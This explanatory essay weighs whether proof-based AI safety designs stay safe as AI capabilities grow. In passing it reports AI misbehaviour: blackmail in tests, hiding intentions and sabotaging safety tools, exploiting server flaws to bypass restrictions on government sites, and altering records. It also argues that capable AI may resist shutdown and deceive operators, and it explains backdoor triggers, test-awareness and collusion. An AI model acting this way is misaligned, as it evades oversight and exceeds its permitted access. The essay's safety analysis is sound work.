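# Whether provably safe AI designs hold up as AI capabilities grow

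## What problem are provably safe designs meant to avoid?

Provably safe AI is a family of proposals for using mathematical proof to control powerful AI systems. In these designs, a separate program checks an AI's output and lets it take effect only if a proof shows that the output meets a written safety rule. Most current AI safety work relies instead on training a model to behave well, testing it, and counting on the good behaviour to continue after release. The proposals appeal to people who doubt that it will continue. They fear that in situations unlike anything in its training, an AI will keep its skills but not the values it acquired.

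### How a model gets its values

A large language model is a neural network, a huge set of numbers called weights that turns an input into an output. Nobody writes the weights by hand. They start out random, and a training program gives the network an example, scores the output, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. The first examples are mostly ordinary text, from which the network learns to predict the next word. Later, the developers score whole answers and finished tasks to reward the conduct they want. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says on its research page *Alignment* that it trains Claude "to be helpful, harmless, and honest".

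The goals and dispositions that come out of this process are the model's trained values. No line of code contains them, and their origins can surprise the people who did the training. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic traced Claude models' use of blackmail in tests to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. In another Anthropic experiment, described in IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, a model trained on coding tasks began to hide its intentions and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to do either.

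Good behaviour in training does not guarantee good behaviour in new situations, and more training reduces this risk but cannot eliminate it. Suppose two networks give identical answers in every training situation, one because it serves the user's interests and the other because it seeks approval from whoever scores the answers. Both earn the same score, so the score gives no basis for favouring the first. Their answers differ only in situations that training never covered, such as one where the scorer is easy to fool.

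In theory, skills can also fail to carry over to cases not seen in training. For example, a network might learn to add only the numbers it has seen. So anyone who expects skills, but not values, to carry over has to explain why the two differ.

### The sharp left turn

The best-known explanation is Nate Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI. "Alignment" here means that an AI pursues what its makers intend, and "capability generalization" means that its skills carry over to unfamiliar situations.

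The argument starts from a forecast that a team will eventually build an AI whose skills reach far enough beyond its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and to threaten the world largely on its own. The AI probably won't need specific training for its greatest feats, just as humans reached the Moon without having evolved specifically to build rockets.

Soares expects skills to generalize this far because many different training tasks teach the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully. In his view, a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, just as the laws of arithmetic underlie particular facts about sharing out apples. He compares good capabilities to an "attractor well" because a system that starts to gain them tends to keep gaining them. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the same point about feedback in a passage that Steven Byrnes quotes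 in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). Yudkowsky argues that a wrong belief produces wrong predictions, and that reality "hits back" at those.

An AI's goals are not corrected in this way. In Soares's picture, the well has one free parameter, which is what the AI is trying to achieve. Accurate thinking is equally useful for good and terrible goals, so becoming better at thinking does not move the AI towards the goal its makers intended.

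Greater capability may even make an AI system less likely to accept shutdown. Staying switched on helps with almost any goal, and a trained habit of accepting shutdown interferes with staying on. Soares predicts that a capable enough system will override such habits by default and will deceive its operators where deception is useful.

The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for the stage at which an AI's capabilities generalize widely and its alignment does not generalize with them. This could happen through an AI rewriting itself into something smarter, but the term does not require that. Humans outstripped the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

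Soares illustrates the danger with an imaginary company, OpenMind. Its researchers train AI systems in video games and simulations to pursue goals stated in English. They teach the systems to let designated characters remove them from a game, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. The systems also learn to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, and the researchers conclude that alignment was easy. Then one system's capabilities begin to generalize far beyond its training. Its training to avoid fooling itself carries over to the new situations, but its training to accept shutdown does not.

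The main evidence is an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors whose hunger and sexual desire led them to pass on their genes, and these drives worked well enough at the time. When their descendants became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as a goal, and they invented condoms. This is a single case, and people disagree about how to read it. Byrnes reports that Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace reply that humanity has not died out and most people still want children, so evolution's "alignment" has held up tolerably well.

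One reader of Soares's post granted that accurate thinking and the stubborn pursuit of goals might share a deep structure, but asked why an AI should develop both at the same time. Matter and energy are equivalent too, yet learning to harness vast amounts of energy did not let anyone manufacture vast amounts of matter. Similarly, an AI could become a superhuman scientist long before it began to resist shutdown. The post doesn't estimate how long that gap would last, and a long one would give people time to use such systems safely.

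The argument is also hard to test in advance, as Soares admits. If it is right, AI systems will score better and better on measures of alignment before the turn, so good scores do not count against it. Soares says a technical understanding of intelligence might count against it, as might seeing AI pass certain levels of ability without the turn. The second condition is vague because Soares expects to recognise those levels only when he sees them.

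The opposing view, which Byrnes attributes to Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope, is that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. In Byrnes's summary, it is usually much easier to work out what people want than how to bring it about. Someone with no idea how to make a super-plague can still be firmly against making one. So if training can give an AI human preferences at all, it can give it preferences about things nobody yet knows how to do, and those preferences can guide the AI well past the limits of its present skills. When it is unsure, it can ask a human or act cautiously. Pope adds that the human case gives no reason to expect a sudden jump in ability, because humans pulled ahead of other animals by passing on ideas far faster, and language models already share that advantage.

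Byrnes thinks the dispute depends largely on how much the AI does alone. Science advances when people generate ideas, pick out the ones that make sense, and build on those. While humans take part at every step, they can restate what they want as new options appear. An AI that ran the whole loop by itself would keep producing options and concepts that nobody had considered when training it, and its motive to obey would have to persist through all of them. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic that it would. In early 2025 he also judged that no public model yet ran this loop to any significant degree, though that may no longer be true.

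### Trained dispositions in current models

Trained values have recently failed in a more ordinary way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and bypassing restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing "I may have information regarding this case" and leaving the name and contact fields blank.

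Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. But it also said that its alignment training was not yet enough for skills such as search and computer use, according to a Ukrainian news report by Dmytro Syzov (2026), *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*. This fits the worry about generalization fairly closely, since the models had learned to use a computer before they learned the restraint that should go with it. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic had already blamed earlier break-ins by its models partly on "motivated reasoning" and on a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

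Developers can repair such faults once they find them. Anthropic says its newer models no longer resort to blackmail in the original tests. But when its alignment researchers built new scenarios, they found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Optimists and pessimists can both find support in these results, which don't show a sharp left turn but don't rule one out.

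One difficulty with testing is that models often recognise a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real use at OpenAI. The tests gave agents long tasks in which they ran into warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six models behaved worse in the tests than in real use, which is more reassuring than the reverse. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

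An automated audit at Anthropic found signs in 43 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2 transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice, compared with 32 percent for the earlier Claude Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) cites these figures from the company's documentation and complains that the company barely estimates how this awareness changes behaviour. Without such an estimate, a good test result is weaker evidence of how a model behaves outside the test.

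### Proof in place of a disposition

A different response is to check the AI's output instead of relying on its disposition. Soares did not have this in mind. In a footnote to the 2022 post, he calls the search for provable safety guarantees "silly". His own standard is far lower, since he would call an advanced AI "safe" if its chance of killing more than a billion people were under 50 percent.

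A small example shows what a guarantee would involve. A robot arm's gripper slides along a straight rail and must never enter a marked zone that begins 100 centimetres from the start of the rail. An AI chooses the moves, and nobody knows whether to trust it. Let *p* be the gripper's position and *d* the forward move the AI requests, both in centimetres.

The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. For the arm it is short: *p* < 100 at all times.

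The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. Suppose that in this model the gripper travels directly to its new position, the actual move differs from the requested one by at most 10 percent, and the gripper stays put when it receives no command. If the AI requests a forward move of *d*, the gripper then moves forward by at most 1.1*d*.

The verifier produces a proof that the specification holds within the world model. For each request, it tries to show that *p* + 1.1*d* < 100. With the gripper at 90, a request for 9 passes, because the worst case is 99.9. A request for 9.5 fails, because the worst case is 100.45, and the arm stays still. A perfectly accurate arm would have stopped safely at 99.5, so in that case the verifier would have blocked a harmless move. Requests to move backwards always pass.

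These rules keep the gripper outside the zone for any length of time. It starts outside, and at each step it either makes an approved move, which leaves it outside, or stays still.

A formal proof sets out an argument like this as a list of statements in an exact language, each of which is either an assumption or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. A small trusted program called a proof checker confirms each step. Because checking is mechanical, it does not matter who or what found the proof, though finding it may take great ingenuity. Lean, a widely used system, can confirm a formal proof "with perfect confidence", in Byrnes's words, and researchers already have AI systems search for proofs that Lean then checks.

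When a world model is probabilistic, the verifier produces a sound probability bound, a number that the true risk within the model cannot exceed. For example, if the arm has at most a one-in-a-million chance per move of overshooting by more than 10 percent, the chance that it enters the zone during a thousand moves is at most one in a thousand.

The proof does not depend on the AI's goals, so it would still hold if someone swapped in a cleverer planner, or a hostile one, as long as the planner could affect the world only through its requests. But safety still depends on the world model and the specification being right. If a hot motor makes the arm overshoot by 15 percent, the approved request for 9 carries the gripper to 100.35, inside the zone. This is model error, a difference between the world model and the real world that matters for safety. If a worker leans across the line, the gripper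 can hit them at 95 without breaking the rule. This is a specification gap, a difference between what the specification says and what its writers meant.

Proving that an arm on a rail is safe takes one rule and one line of physics. The AI that Soares fears would master whole sciences, and Byrnes points out that moral philosophy, law and business lack the perfect outside judgement available in formal mathematics. The first question is whether a proof can still keep such a system safe as its capabilities grow, or whether the failure feared in trained values would reappear in the specification and the world model. The second is whether, if the proof does hold, a system bound by it could compete with one that is not.

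## What exactly has been proposed?

Several researchers developed designs of this kind separately. At the UK government's 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, four of them realised how much their plans had in common. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) then named and defined this family of designs and set out scales for comparing its members. The co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who each have a design in the family, so the paper is a statement by proponents. The co-authors trace the combination of world model, specification and verifier to a problem-solving program from 1961 and do not claim to have invented it.

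### The definition

In a guaranteed safe AI system, a world model, a safety specification and a verifier together produce a quantitative safety guarantee. The definition has three criteria:

1. The specification encodes society's limits on risk, ideally after collective deliberation. A limit might be a maximum number of accidents of a given severity per year.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the AI system meets the specification within the world model. A proof qualifies, and so does an upper bound on the probability of a violation. The definition also admits an asymptotic guarantee, meaning an estimate that approaches the right answer as computing power grows without limit.
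3. The world model covers every future effect of the system and its surroundings that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it errs towards overestimating them.

The robot arm's 10 percent margin is an overestimate of this sort, since most moves will overshoot by less. One margin is enough for an arm on a rail, but for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, the model would need to include the many facts about the world that determine whether advice does harm.

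Formally, a policy *π* gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations and actions. A world model *m* takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification *ψ* gives each pair (*π*, *m*) a score between 0 and 1, and the verifier *V* computes or estimates that score. The system qualifies if *V*(*π*, *m*) falls in a permitted range. If the score is the probability of an accident, for example, the range might be 0 to 0.001.

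The world model returns a set of distributions, known as a credal set, because people cannot put a single probability on everything, a problem called Knightian uncertainty. If nobody knows how often a hot motor overshoots, the set can include every rate from 0 to 5 percent, and the guarantee has to hold for all of them.

The policy *π* can stand for an AI together with the equipment around it. For the robot arm, *π* is the unknown planner plus the check that blocks unsafe requests. The definition also covers cases where engineers prove a property of a neural network itself before they deploy it.

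### Three scales

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges' intuitions | Improvised tests |
| 2 | AI-generated causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
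| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written, for limited properties | Randomised tests from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physics | Logic, with neural networks recognising some concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failure |
| 5 | None needed: the specification covers all possible worlds | AI-written parts, all audited by people | The same search, guided by the AI's internal states |
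| 6 | | Hand-written and comprehensive | Covers every input, given unlimited time |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | As 6, starting where failure seems likeliest |
| 8 | | | As 7, with a known limit on what remains unchecked |
| 9 | | | Sound bound on the probability of failure, or a proof |
| 10 | | | As 9, with a proof short enough for people to check |

On the world-model scale, the step from level 2 to level 3 adds human understanding. At level 2, an AI generates models of what causes what, and developers check that it gives enough weight to models that scientists already accept. At level 3, experts have audited the models themselves. Level 5, the top of the scale, has no world model because it covers claims that are true in every possible world, such as the claim that a sorting algorithm always puts a list in order. One system can combine several levels, with rigorous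 models of its sensors and looser ones of the people around it.

Specifications at levels 3 and 6 of the scale are both written by hand but differ in scope. "The drone stays inside this region" belongs at level 3, while a formal rule against harming people in general would need level 6. At level 4, a neural network might classify whether a concept such as "injured" applies to a situation, in which case the proof is only as reliable as the network's classifications.

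Verifier levels 1 to 5 are forms of testing. Levels 6 and 7 would eventually cover every possible input, but after any finite time nobody can know how much remains unchecked. Level 8 provides that information. Level 9 requires a sound bound, and a formal proof that failure is impossible also qualifies. Level 10 adds little to such a proof, because people can trust a proof checker of a few hundred lines without following the proof.

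Only levels 8, 9 and 10 count as strong guarantees. The definition is looser and accepts asymptotic guarantees, so a system with a level 6 verifier can meet it without offering a strong guarantee.

The specifications for the paper's eight sample applications vary widely in how close they come to a checkable rule. For an AI that translates programs from C to Rust, the specification is that both programs behave identically and that the new one lacks certain classes of security flaw. For a medical adviser, it is to "precisely diagnose diseases" and recommend effective treatment, which someone would still have to define mathematically.

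### The Open Agency Architecture

David "davidad" Dalrymple published the most ambitious of the designs in 2022. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* proposes building an AI that could end the "acute risk period", when powerful AI might cause a catastrophe. The plan separates three jobs: learning how the world works and what people want, planning, and acting. MuZero, a game-playing program, has a similar separation, though its world model wasn't designed for people to read.

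Kolly and Segerie, in *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, give a plainer account, which Dalrymple proofread. Together the two posts describe these steps:

1. AI systems help to turn scientific knowledge into a formal world model, which people review line by line. Other AI systems help stakeholders express their wishes in the model's language, and search for outcomes that satisfy the stated wishes but that people would hate.
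2. A training program develops policies inside the world model by trial and error. A model checker, an algorithm that examines a system's possible behaviours, then proves limits on how badly a policy could do. AI can suggest where the checker should look, which affects its speed but not its correctness.
3. A bargaining procedure selects a policy that balances the stakeholders' wishes. Their representatives read reports on it and decide together whether to deploy it.
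4. The policy directs narrower agents, each with a time limit. The top-level policy might run for a week before renewal, and a narrow agent for a minute.

The proof is about a trained controller, the top-level policy. Kolly and Segerie compare its world model to a mix of Google Earth and two video games, and say that building it could be one of the most ambitious scientific projects in history. Dalrymple expected the work to cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.

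The plan depends on four hypotheses. The *scientific sufficiency hypothesis* is that people and AI can build a world model that is accurate enough for the task and that human experts can collectively understand. The model doesn't need to resolve every question in physics, because a policy that passes the check would avoid risky physics experiments.

The *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* is that a manageable list of prohibitions can rule out catastrophe without capturing everything people value. Formally, each prohibition gives a possible future a score of zero or less, and the hypothesis holds that humanity is very probably safe if all the scores stay near zero. Dalrymple compares this to protecting your hearing by keeping music below 80 decibels, which you can do without knowing anything about music.

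The *model-checking feasibility hypothesis* is that developers will be able to train policies whose behaviour a model checker can bound, and soon enough for a sufficiently powerful coalition to prefer this approach. The *time-bounded optimization thesis* is that training can produce agents that perform well within a time limit and do not lock in their influence beyond it. Dalrymple was "pretty confident" of this thesis. One method is to make an agent's reward turn negative if it carries on too long.

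He also expected that if any hypothesis were false, the team would find out before deployment, and the plan would fail without causing a catastrophe. This is convincing for model checking, where failure means that no proof appears, but less so for the world model and the specification, since a verifier can produce a valid proof from a model that omits a hazard.

### The gatekeeper

By March 2024 Dalrymple considered the 2022 draft largely outdated. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out his replacement, written for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. The new design still separates modelling from planning but begins with narrower jobs, such as balancing an electricity grid. It uses a gatekeeper, which means an AI's output takes effect only after the verifier approves it.

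To safeguard a grid controller, engineers would first work with AI models to describe the grid mathematically and specify what counts as safe. Teams of people would audit the result, because every later step depends on it. A specification might limit the probability that the controller injures someone who would have been unharmed had the controller done nothing.

The developers then adapt a powerful general model into a specialised neural network that is easier to verify, for example by shrinking it or training it further. Another adapted model searches for a proof that the network meets the specification and attaches a certificate, which is extra information that makes the proof easy to check. The proof checker is formally verified. When a proof fails, the verifier may find a situation in which the network violates the specification, which the developers can add to the training.

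Checking continues after deployment, when software compares incoming data with the world model for signs that the two have diverged. If verification of the main controller fails, a backup takes over, which performs less well but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. The design also allows a fast verifier to check each decision as it arises, as with the robot arm. This can greatly reduce computation, because nobody has to check every possible situation in advance.

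Dalrymple places the world models at levels 2 to 4 and the safety verification at levels 7 to 9. An earlier version of the thesis required sound bounds. The revision also accepts asymptotic estimates if they include a search for the worst case, so the lowest level it allows falls just short of a strong guarantee.

### Provably compliant systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, would generally not deploy a neural network at all. They propose three steps:

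1. AI discovers useful knowledge and algorithms.
2. AI rewrites them as "proof-carrying code", which is ordinary software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets its specification.
3. A worldwide industry standard requires powerful hardware to run only code that carries a suitable proof.

George Necula introduced proof-carrying code in a 1998 thesis. Tegmark and Omohundro propose using AI to extend it to much more complex properties, while leaving the specifications to humans.

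Tegmark and Omohundro see two ways of turning a network's knowledge into software. An AI could write the program itself, much as a physicist turns an intuitive sense of how objects fall into an equation. Or a second AI could extract the algorithm that the first one's network has learned, using mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside. They argue that neural networks are excellent learners, but that conventional software can run a learned algorithm just as efficiently. This only helps if someone can extract the algorithm in a form that a verifier can handle. They accept that an AI able to write out its own knowledge might already have human-level general intelligence, and that the method could then come too late.

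The guarantees would also cover hardware. A "provable contract" is secure hardware that checks a formal rule before it allows a physical action. A "provable meta-contract" controls who may create or change such rules, for example through a specified voting procedure. Suppose terrorists want an AI to design and spread a virus. The design software would not produce a sequence without a safety proof, the DNA synthesiser would not make one, and the drones would not fly. Devices would also erase their cryptographic keys if they detected tampering, so that an attacker could not take them over.

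Tegmark and Omohundro call provably safe design the only guaranteed way to control an AI more capable than people. They reason that a computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a capable adversary may find that way. The argument shows that a safe system has a proof in principle, but not that anyone can find the proof or that the mathematical description matches the physical device.

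Dalrymple and colleagues put a world model built up from physics in this way at level 4. The early targets, such as a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials, need only level 3 specifications. Tegmark and Omohundro also envisage a meta-contract that encodes "basic human values", which would need a specification at a far higher level.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio's design removes the AI's goals rather than constraining them. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. They want to limit affordances and goal-directedness while letting intelligence grow.

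*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system with two parts. A world model generates theories that explain the data, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. People could use the system for scientific research, for designing safer successors, or as a guardrail that checks the actions of an ordinary AI agent, which is the use closest to a gatekeeper.

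LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that follows Bengio's scientific direction, is developing the idea. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages. In the first, software converts source material into statements that are either true or false, and keeps claims separate from facts. For example, if a company announces that its product is safe, the dataset records only that the company said so (*AI Safety*, 2026). This is meant to make the system treat human goals and opinions as things to explain rather than adopt. So far, LawZero has published requirements for this stage but no finished algorithm.

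In the second stage, a neural network called the Predictor learns to estimate how probable one statement is, given others. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the starting assumptions and the evidence. For harder questions, another component suggests intermediate statements, such as the outline of a proof, for the Predictor to assess. Training uses a fixed dataset and never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts this with the training of current assistants, which rewards them for pleasing people.

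The third stage is deployment. Suppose an AI agent proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely specified harms are with and without the patch. If the patch raises that likelihood by more than a set threshold, ordinary code blocks it and can switch to a safe fallback.

These individual decisions do not come with proofs. The 2026 paper proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a Predictor that would be dangerous behind its guardrail. The theorem does not cover misuse, or mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. It also measures danger by the ideal posterior, not by the real world, so a hazard that the data do not reveal can still get through.

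Scientist AI is the loosest fit in the family. Dalrymple and colleagues put world models learned in this Bayesian way at level 2, or at level 4 if they pass further checks. The specification describes harms in ordinary language, which a neural network has to interpret, and this puts it close to level 2. The guarantees Bengio and colleagues offered in 2025 were asymptotic, which corresponds to verifier level 6.

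### The designs compared

The four designs verify something smaller or simpler than a general-purpose language model as it emerges from training, or, in Bengio's case, estimate the risk of each output. None requires a proof about such a model. In the table, "≈" marks a level inferred from the design's description.

| Design | What it checks | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
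| Open Agency Architecture | A trained controller, before deployment | ≈3 | ≈5 | ≈9 |
| Gatekeeper | A specialised controller, or each of its decisions | 2–4 | ≈5 | 7–9 |
| Provably compliant systems | Software that AI writes, and the hardware that runs it | 4 | ≈3 at first, ≈6 or higher later | ≈9 |
| Scientist AI as a guardrail | Each proposed output or action, by estimate | 2, or 4 with further checks | ≈2 | ≈6 |

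## Why might a proof hold where trained values fail?

The proponents' central argument is that a safety guarantee can survive a jump in capability that trained values might not survive. Its parts appear in Dalrymple's posts and in the 2024 paper that defined the family:

1. Evidence that an AI has good values comes from a limited set of situations, and may tell us little about situations of a different kind.
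2. A proof covers every input that the world model allows, however unlike the training data.
3. A sound proof checker accepts only correct proofs, whoever or whatever wrote them.
4. The check uses no information about how developers made the AI or what the AI wants.
5. The AI's output can affect the world only after the checker approves it.

An AI therefore cannot get approval for output that would break the specification within the world model, whatever led it to produce that output.

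Researchers have many explanations for why a capable AI might misbehave in unfamiliar situations. For example, it may have learned a goal that only resembled the intended one during training, or it may have behaved well because it knew people were watching. In the comments on his 2022 plan, Dalrymple argues that, whatever the cause, the harm comes from the misbehaviour, and that "Model-checking could rule that out entirely (relative to the formal specification)".

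The proof restricts only what the AI does, and only in the respects that the specification covers. If a planner has values hostile to the people around the robot arm but never requests a move that could take the gripper past the 100-centimetre line, the verifier will approve all its requests.

### Every input instead of a sample

Test results support a prediction only as far as the future resembles the tests. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in. Its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only in the same conditions. If other drivers get used to the car and start driving more aggressively around it, the estimate may no longer apply. Powerful AI would make this problem worse, because using it would create situations nobody has seen before.

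Testing can also miss a fault that is there from the start. A saboteur can build a trigger into a neural network that is about as hard to find as a cryptographic key. Suppose the arm's planner behaves perfectly until a particular 64-digit binary code appears in its camera image, and then requests a move of 50 centimetres. There are about 18 billion billion such codes, so a laboratory that tried a billion per second would need nearly 600 years to try them all. The verifier can block the move without finding the code. With the gripper at 90, a request for 50 gives a worst case of 145, so the arm stays still.

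Engineers who verify a controller before deployment need to prove a statement about all its possible inputs. In *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023), Dalrymple argues that only such a statement can rule out failures in untested situations. As evidence that people can prove such statements, he cites VNN-COMP, a competition for programs that verify neural networks. He does not expect anyone to prove that an unlucky coincidence will never cause a catastrophe, but he thinks a verifier could guarantee a limit on the probability of one.

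A proof about a controller would also cover skills the controller picks up after deployment. Its policy already includes its response to every possible history of observations, including whatever it learns from them. This matters for the sharp left turn because Soares, in a 2022 sequel to his original post, predicts that many of an AI's gains in ability will come from outside its training, much as people owe many of their abilities to culture and textbooks rather than genes. But if developers retrained the controller, they would have a new policy and would need a new proof.

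### Proofs from an untrusted source

The AI that finds the proof may be one that nobody trusts. This is acceptable if the checker is sound. Let *C* be the checker, *c* a certificate that comes with a policy *π*, *M* the set of world models and *ψ* the specification. Then *C* is sound if the following holds:

For every *π* and every *c*, if *C* accepts *π* with *c*, then *π* satisfies *ψ* in every model in *M*.

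"Every *c*" includes certificates that a hostile superintelligence has spent years refining. If *π* would break *ψ* in even one of the models, no certificate will make *C* accept *π*. *C* also rejects a safe policy if nobody can find a proof for it.

A capable AI can speed up the search for a proof without anyone having to trust it. Suppose engineers want to prove that *x*(10 − *x*) stays below 30 for every *x* from 0 to 10. A technique called branch and bound cuts the range into pieces and calculates a ceiling for each piece by multiplying the largest *x* in it by the largest value of 10 − *x*. A single piece has a ceiling of 10 × 10 = 100, which is too high. Ten equal pieces are too few, because the piece from 4 to 5 has a ceiling of 5 × 6 = 30. Eleven equal pieces are enough, but six also work if the cuts are at 2.9, 4.2, 5.1, 6.1 and 7.6.

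An AI could choose where to cut. Bad or deliberately useless cuts would waste the engineers' time, but the AI could not get a false statement past the checker, because a simple trusted program calculates each ceiling and confirms that the pieces leave no gaps. Dalrymple's plan relies on algorithms like this, in which heuristics, or rules of thumb, affect speed but not correctness.

This division of labour also reduces the risk of collusion. In some other safety proposals, one AI argues for an answer and a second AI criticises it. The two might cooperate to deceive the human judge, and Dalrymple agrees with Yudkowsky that such collusion probably becomes nearly certain as the AIs become more superintelligent. He thinks AI systems that only help a checker calculate bounds have little scope to coordinate or seek power.

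A capable AI might instead attack the checker, or the computer it runs on. Dalrymple would formally verify both before training any model large enough to cause a serious accident. Verifying the checker may take further checkers, but the series can end with one that people verify by hand in Lean. He cites HACMS, a US military research programme on secure software, to show that engineers can isolate a program well enough that it cannot hack its way out.

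The argument also requires containment, because it fails if the AI can act on the world without approval. Dalrymple's 2023 list includes strict control over physical access to the machines and a limit on the complexity of any plan that leaves them, so that the plan has no room for long hidden messages. Dalrymple and colleagues leave the choice of containment method open.

### No need to understand the AI

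Many other safety proposals require people to work out what an AI is thinking. In one that Soares criticizes, developers train a second system to report what the main AI knows. Soares expects that just as the main AI's capabilities begin to generalize, it will start using concepts that the second system cannot interpret. A proof checker avoids this difficulty because it accepts certificates only in a language fixed in advance. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a guarantee could hold even for an AI that nobody can interpret.

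Dalrymple accepts that no one will ever fully understand a useful neural network. A model checker works with the whole network, including the parts no one can follow. For the world model, however, he would discard any machine-learned knowledge that people could not understand. He expects scientific principles and safety requirements to be far simpler than detailed plans. In Go, for example, anyone can learn the rules, but no one fully understands how the best programs play. People would therefore check the principles and requirements and leave the plan to the verifier.

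Dalrymple's design also removes a common incentive for an AI to mislead people. An AI trained to produce plans that people approve of can succeed with plans that merely look good. In Dalrymple's design, people comment on simulated outcomes only to identify missing safety rules, and the AI is not rewarded for their approval.

### Does the plan avoid the hard part?

In a comment on the 2022 post, Soares summarised part of the plan and named two weaknesses. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* lists the comment as a critique, but a reader of the review objected that Soares had presented it as a summary and had not set out to attack the plan.

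Soares illustrates the plan with a task he often uses. An AI must put two strawberries on a plate that are identical cell by cell, though not molecule by molecule, and have no other large effect on the world. This requires very advanced biotechnology as well as restraint. People would first build a world model that extends from quantum chemistry up to strawberries and plates. They would treat it as a set of models, hoping that at least one is close to reality. Then they would write a logical statement that, in every model, a given policy very probably completes the task and does nothing else important. An untrusted AI would search for a policy and a proof that the statement holds for it.

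One weakness is that finding such a policy is "essentially the task of building and aligning an AGI", meaning an AI with general abilities at or above the human level. Dalrymple already accepted that his planning stage might contain an AI that powerful, and argued that formal specifications and model checking would point it at the right objective. This is a reasonable answer to the "aligning" part of the objection, because developers could reject bad policies that the search produced, but it doesn't ensure that the search will produce a good one. A misaligned AI might deliberately produce only policies that fail the checks, leaving the developers with a safe system that does no work.

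Dalrymple gave a similar answer to a reader who doubted that a checker could ever handle a realistic world model, which has too many possible states to examine one by one. He said a checker can group states together and still produce sound bounds. If the bounds are too loose to justify confidence, he said, the policy stays contained, and the result is a failed project rather than runaway growth in an AI's abilities. He did not expect existing methods to scale well, and in 2023 he put the chance of the whole plan working in time at only about 30 percent.

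The other weakness is more serious for safety. Soares points out that an AI able to find the policy "is putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". Suppose the robot arm's specification forbids any object from entering the marked zone, but its world model leaves out throwing. A policy that throws a wrench into the zone could then pass the check. The AI could find such a policy without malice, because ordinary optimization will tend to exploit the flaw if it offers an easier way to score well. Economists call this pattern Goodhart's law.

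However capable an AI becomes, it cannot make a sound checker accept a false proof. But if the specification or the world model is wrong, a more capable AI can find more policies that come with a valid proof and still do harm.

Dalrymple's main defence is to require that the policy be safe in every model in the set. As Soares explains it, the hope is that for any harmful trick, at least one model predicts the harm, so the policy fails the check. But the set must not be too broad, because no useful policy would pass if the set allowed for every freak accident that physics permits. Soares told Dalrymple that much of the plan's success depends on this balance, and that if the balance is achievable, someone should be able to show it in a toy example. By Soares's account, Dalrymple agreed and had such a demonstration on his list. Soares also thought a precise logical statement of this kind would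 be worth having even if it could not withstand a superintelligent adversary.

A broader objection is that the plan evades the central problem of alignment. Soares made this objection in 2022 to a different proposal, Eric Drexler's idea of splitting AI into separate services that each do a limited job. He described it as "attempting to route around the problems that seem to me to be central". In Soares's view, such a split either fails to capture "the heart of intelligence" or leaves one service so capable that it contains "a whole alignment problem (hard parts and all)".

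Dalrymple quoted these remarks and responded in defense of his plan. He did not dispute that it avoids the central problem, if that problem is building a system to which humanity would happily defer forever. He thought people would eventually need a more ambitious way of teaching AI what they value. He would prefer an AI that people could trust as a virtuous moral agent, but he proposed his plan as a compromise because he feared that general AI would arrive before theory had advanced far enough for anyone to build such an agent.

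Another commenter thought this definition of the central problem was too ambitious, and defined it instead as building a system that gains new understanding, in whatever fields an impressive real-world task requires, without killing people. Dalrymple's concession does not cover this narrower problem, which his plan would have to solve. The commenter also worried that the plan, like similar proposals, might be "playing shell games" with the source of its large effects on the world.

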